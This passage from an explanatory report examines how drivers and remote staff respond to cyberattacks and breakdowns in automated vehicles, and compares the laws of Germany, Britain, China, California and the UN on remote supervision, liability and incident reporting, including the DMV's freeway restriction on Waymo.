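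Later studies also support training. Ban and Jeon summarise a Level 3 experiment by Wang and colleagues (2024), in which training led to more visual scanning and timely braking, but some drivers ignored or misunderstood warnings. In *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, Petkac (2026) compared a training method called 3M with a placebo programme before simulated attacks on automated driving. Drivers trained with 3M looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. Both groups had been through a training session, which makes the comparison stronger.

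A warning can also make things worse by drawing the driver's eyes away from the road. Ban and Jeon cite work by Payre and colleagues in which some drivers looked at a ransom demand for more than 12 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels about 370 m in 12 seconds. A short spoken instruction would let drivers keep watching the road. In Ban and Jeon's experiment, 13 of the 45 participants said they would like spoken alerts that explained the situation and suggested what to do.

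### How far do these results apply?

The samples are too small for precise estimates. In Aliebrahimi's experiment, 14 of 20 drivers stopped at the rapidly changing traffic lights, so the true share among similar drivers could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. Nobody stopped for the flickering panel, but the true share could still be up to about 14%. The participants were also mostly young, and many were well educated. In the Coventry robotaxi study, 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate.

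Most participants probably expected something to happen, because they knew they were in an experiment and several of these studies exposed each person to an anomaly every few minutes. Real drivers may never experience a cyberattack, which suggests they would be slower to notice one. Simulators also can't hurt anybody, and some of Payre and colleagues' drivers said the hacking hadn't felt real. Real danger might make people respond sooner, or make them panic.

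None of these experiments combined an attack with rain, snow or fog, although the flashing light resembled severe glare. Bad weather would make it harder to recognise an attack, because a driver could easily blame sensor errors on the snow.

Training may lead drivers to stop unnecessarily, which these studies didn't measure. Nearly every blank screen or false warning light on real roads comes from an ordinary fault, so if trained drivers pulled over for all of them, they could make many needless stops on busy roads for each attack the training helped with. Researchers would need to include harmless faults in their tests and count how often trained drivers stop when continuing would be safer. A good protocol might tell drivers to take over and leave the road at the next safe place, and to stop at once only if the steering or brakes behave strangely.

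The largest gap in the research is how remote staff would respond. All these experiments put one person in one vehicle, but in an attack on a driverless fleet, a few agents might have to deal with hundreds of vehicles at once. The closest evidence comes from the San Francisco power cut, when agents received a large number of genuine requests. In an attack, some requests and camera images might be false, and agents would have to decide which were genuine while the queue grew.

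Operators could test this safely by giving agents a simulated shift of routine requests, falsifying the images from a few vehicles, and then spreading the attack to the rest of the fleet. The useful measures would be how long the agents took to suspect an attack, how many harmful suggestions they approved before then, and how often they stopped the fleet for an ordinary network fault.

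## What human role does the law require?

If a driverless taxi stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue, the police at the scene have to reach someone who can move the car or keep it still, whether the cause is a flood, a failed computer or a hacker. Afterwards, someone has to take responsibility for any damage. Countries have different rules on both matters, and some of these rules are not yet in force.

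| Place | Position at the end of 2026 | Who must be reachable | What that person can do | How fast | Who answers for a crash or a blocked road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | In force since 2021 | A technical supervisor | Approve a manoeuvre or switch the automation off | Without delay, but no figure | The vehicle's keeper, backed by compulsory insurance |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024, main duties await detailed rules | A licensed operator, if nobody on board is in charge | Left to the detailed rules | Left to the detailed rules | The company behind the system or the operator; an insurer pays victims first |
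| California | In force, with parts phased in during 2026 | Remote support staff | Stop the car, keep it stopped, or have it moved as officials direct | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials | The company that holds the permit |
| China | National guidelines and city ordinances | A remote safety officer | Depends on the city | No national figure | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager |

The table leaves out the planned United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which governs the approval of vehicles and has not taken effect.

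### Germany: a supervisor who approves but does not drive

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since July 2021. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

Under the Act, a vehicle may not break traffic rules on its own, even if, for example, the only way past a broken-down lorry is across a solid line. Instead, it stops in a minimal risk condition, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor enough data to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle drives round the lorry by itself. The supervisor may also suggest a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

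When a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take whatever steps road safety requires. The Act sets no specific response time, so the duty is flexible but hard to enforce in an event like the San Francisco power cut. A court would have to decide whether a supervisor with 50 waiting cars had responded without delay.

German law requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the remote link fails or if somebody gains unauthorised access to it, though the response to unauthorised access depends on the vehicle detecting the intrusion. UN Regulation No. 155, which covers cybersecurity, prescribes no such response.

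After a crash, the injured person can claim from the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, without proving that anyone was at fault. The keeper's liability for deaths and injuries in a driverless crash is capped at €10 million, twice the usual limit, and its insurance must also cover the supervisor. The keeper must make sure someone carries out the supervisor's duties, so it can't excuse a blocked road by saying that no supervisor was on duty.

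### Britain: an Act waiting for its rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates journeys with a responsible person on board from journeys without one. This person, called the user-in-charge, sits where they could take control but is not driving, much like the fallback-ready user at Level 3. They cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The protection ends if the car signals them to take over and they do not do so within the time allowed.

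When a car is empty or carries only passengers, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. A separate company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. If the car misreads a flooded road, the entity is responsible in the first instance. If the car then stands in the water for an hour because nobody responds, the operator has failed in its duty. One company may hold both roles.

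Regulators will be able to fine either company and order it to correct a problem. Under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, an insurer compensates crash victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties to further regulations, so it sets no response time or staffing level for the stopped taxi. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. In 2025, it also announced that it would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

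### China: a staffing ratio and a pause in permits

China regulates driverless services through national guidelines and city ordinances. The Ministry of Transport's December 2023 guidelines let a fully driverless taxi service use remote safety officers instead of people in the cars, if the city government agrees. The service must have at least one remote officer for every three vehicles.

Shenzhen's ordinance, in force since August 2022, requires a driverless vehicle to be able to switch on its hazard lights and park out of the way of traffic if it malfunctions, or to reduce the danger by other means, such as slowing down or remote takeover. If the vehicle is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager pays and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect. Beijing and Wuhan have their own ordinances.

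After the Wuhan outage, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had halted new permits for automated vehicles. In late July, The Straits Times reported that China had resumed issuing robotaxi licences after a long freeze. Both press reports describe a pause, but a published order would be better evidence of its scope. A freeze on new permits does little about cars that already have them. The suspension of Baidu's Wuhan service was a separate step.

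### The United Nations regulation is not yet law

A United Nations forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. They do not yet apply, although headlines about their "adoption" suggest that they do.

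The regulation is still a draft in the official notice (United Nations, 2026), with the provisional number 185. Countries that belong to the underlying treaty have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. A country that objects in time, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation, is not bound by it.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It goes well beyond UN Regulation No. 157, which is limited to Level 3. Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the automated system is acceptably safe.

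Approval under the regulation will help a manufacturer sell the same vehicle in many countries, but national law will still determine who compensates an injured cyclist or pays to tow a stopped taxi. The regulation will not bind the United States or China, which have the two largest robotaxi fleets, because neither is a party to the treaty.

### California's rules of April 2026

California has the most detailed rules for a stopped robotaxi. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which also allow driverless lorries in the state for the first time (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which have not changed (Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty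 deployment*, 2026).

The rules place nearly every duty on the "manufacturer", which includes a company like Waymo that fits its technology to somebody else's cars. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial service. Since 1 July 2026, a company seeking a permit for ordinary-sized Level 4 vehicles has had to certify that:

- staff who can see the vehicle's situation will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds;
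- police or firefighters standing beside the vehicle can reach those staff equally fast through a voice link;
- the staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs;
- the company will order its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request.

In the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers' calls to Waymo lasted about five minutes on average, mostly on hold. The 30-second rule addresses this delay, but it applies only to emergency officials. Passengers must have a way to talk to staff, but the rules don't limit how long they may wait for an answer or how long a car may wait for remote assistance.

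The two-minute rule only requires the company to send the order in time, and a car stuck in traffic may need much longer to leave. The rules set no deadline for clearing a stopped car from the road. In its application, the company must describe how a failing vehicle will reach a controlled stop and, as far as practicable, move a safe distance from the traffic lanes.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for remote staff, which also apply to commercial services. Remote assistants and remote drivers must be able to stop a vehicle in its path and keep it there. A remote driver needs a state permit, a licence held for three years and a good driving record. A remote assistant needs training, certification for each type of request and a valid driving licence. The text does not require that licence to be American or the assistant to work in the United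 States.

Applicants must also list the weather in which the vehicle can't operate reliably and explain how it recognises that weather. They must describe what happens when hardware, software or the network fails. They must certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyberattacks. This leaves the choice of fallback after an intrusion largely to the company.

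After a crash, California's ordinary liability law determines who pays. To make sure the money is there, the DMV requires a company that tests vehicles to show that it can cover a judgment of $5 million. Since July, police have been able to issue the company a "notice of noncompliance" for traffic violations. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine under the testing rules, but the DMV can use it to start an inquiry.

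### What companies must report

The new rules replace California's disengagement reports. The DMV concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that these reports gave little insight into safety because they mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures. Companies that test with a driver on board now file a monthly report of system failures, listing each time the driver took over because a fault stopped the system from driving reliably.

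For each failure, the company reports the time, the place and the cause in plain language. The cause categories include hardware, software, weather and loss of communication, so the reports could eventually show how often each leads to a takeover. There is no category for cyberattacks, so a company that discovered an intrusion might record it as a software problem, and the public count of attacks would stay at zero.

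Companies that test without a driver also report "immobilizations" each month. The report covers:

- when and where the vehicle stopped, and the speed limit there;
- how many minutes it stood before a person drove it;
- what the company tried first, and how the vehicle was finally moved;
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, a fire or police station, or railway tracks;
- whether other vehicles from the same company were stuck within 50 metres.

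These details would have helped investigators after the power cut, but the definition of an immobilization excludes most of that day's stops. A stop counts only if the vehicle is in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. People had to remove about 60 of Waymo's cars, so probably only about 60 of the 1,593 stops would have qualified. A car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove away on a remote assistant's advice would not count.

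The immobilization report also has no required entry for the cause. It can show that 30 cars stopped on the same evening, but not whether fog, a faulty update or a hacker stopped them. The DMV can ask for more information about particular incidents.

Both monthly duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August if the count starts on 28 April. The rules set these duties for testing permits. A company applying to start a Level 4 commercial service must report its immobilizations from the previous 12 months. The DMV's announcement lists immobilizations among its new safety measures without separating testing from commercial service. Companies may mark parts of their submissions as confidential but must justify each redaction.

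### The order that took Waymo off the freeways

The rules let the DMV restrict a permit without withdrawing it. The DMV can reduce the size of a fleet, limit its hours or area, prohibit driving on certain roads or in certain weather, or require a person in the vehicle. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose these restrictions immediately. The company may request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restrictions stay in force until then.

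Waymo received such an order on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars on Interstate 280, as Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The patrol cars were holding back the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead, which is called a traffic break. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

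The order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, which in effect requires a human driver in its Level 4 cars there. Its taxis still operate on ordinary streets, and the company said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

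The case is closer to the inadequate designs described earlier than to a breakdown, and the DMV's stated reasons did not include weather, a malfunction or an attack. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software sometimes failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after similar incidents in May.

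The DMV could use the same power for weather, for instance by forbidding driverless service during flash flood warnings instead of relying on an operator's internal rules for pausing service. It can also immediately suspend vehicles whose automated system is under an open federal recall. Losing a profitable type of road gives a company a strong reason to fix a problem, while the public keeps the parts of the service that work.

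But the DMV can use this power well only if it has good information. Three cars in a construction zone are easy to see, and Kelety reports that video of the incident with the patrol cars circulated widely. Slow answers from remote staff are not publicly visible in this way. The restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problems, but the published accounts describe no test that its cars have to pass.

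### Should the law fix staffing, location and disclosure?

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while the states license drivers and decide who may operate on their roads. Remote assistance fits awkwardly into this division because it is partly a feature of the vehicle and partly a job that a person does.

On 31 March 2026, Senator Edward Markey, whose inquiry supplied much of the evidence on remote staff, called for federal standards and asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill covering where remote assistants work, their qualifications, the delay on their link to the vehicle, and reporting. Until Congress or NHTSA acts, companies can choose their own limits.

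#### Staffing ratios

China requires at least one remote officer for every three cars, and compliance is easy to check. Under that rule, Waymo would have needed up to 1,000 people on duty for the 3,000 vehicles it had in February 2026, instead of about 70. Covering every hour of the week takes at least four full-time employees per post, so the company would need more than 4,000 employees. With that many staff, a robotaxi would lose much of its cost advantage over a taxi with a driver.

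Companies can reasonably object that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how much help the cars need and stays the same even if they improve. The jobs also differ, since a remote safety officer who monitors three cars does more than an assistant who answers occasional questions.

Extra staff help in a surge. If all 829 Waymo cars in the area of the power cut had sent one request at once, and each request took 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents would have needed about six minutes to answer them all. The 277 agents required by a one-to-three ratio would have needed a minute and a half. But if a lost connection stopped the cars in Wuhan, no number of agents could have helped, because the requests would never have reached them.

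California requires a company to explain how it decides the number of assistants it needs, but sets no minimum. This avoids an arbitrary number but leaves outsiders with little to check. A limit on waiting times, tested under a simulated surge in requests, would address delays to a blocked ambulance more directly than either a required explanation or a minimum number of assistants. The company could meet the limit with more staff, better software or fewer cars on the road.

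#### Location

Markey wants standards for where assistants work, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies he questioned that uses staff abroad. The extra delay from using staff abroad is a weak reason for such a rule when a car is stopped and waiting for advice (see the section on remote staff).

Accountability is the better argument for domestic staff. After a crash, American investigators can more easily question an assistant in Michigan than one in the Philippines, and a state can check a domestic licence against a driving record. Neither advantage prevents mistakes, since an assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus. A rule could instead require companies to keep recordings of every session and make their assistants, wherever they work, available to investigators.

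#### Intervention rates

California has not forced companies to publish the intervention rates that they withheld from the senator, mostly citing trade secrets. A company's safety case must describe what triggers a request, how long responses take, and the average and maximum delay on the link, but it need not give the number of requests.

May Mobility's warning that companies measure interventions differently carries some weight, because the badly defined count in disengagement reports misled people for years. What happened to those reports also shows that the regulator can replace a bad definition with a better one. The DMV could require companies to report the number of requests that a person answered, the share in which the answer changed what the car did, and the longest waits, all per million miles. Competitors would learn something from those figures, but not how the software works.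 Cities need the figures more than further assurances that help is rare, because they have to estimate how many stopped cars their police may have to deal with.
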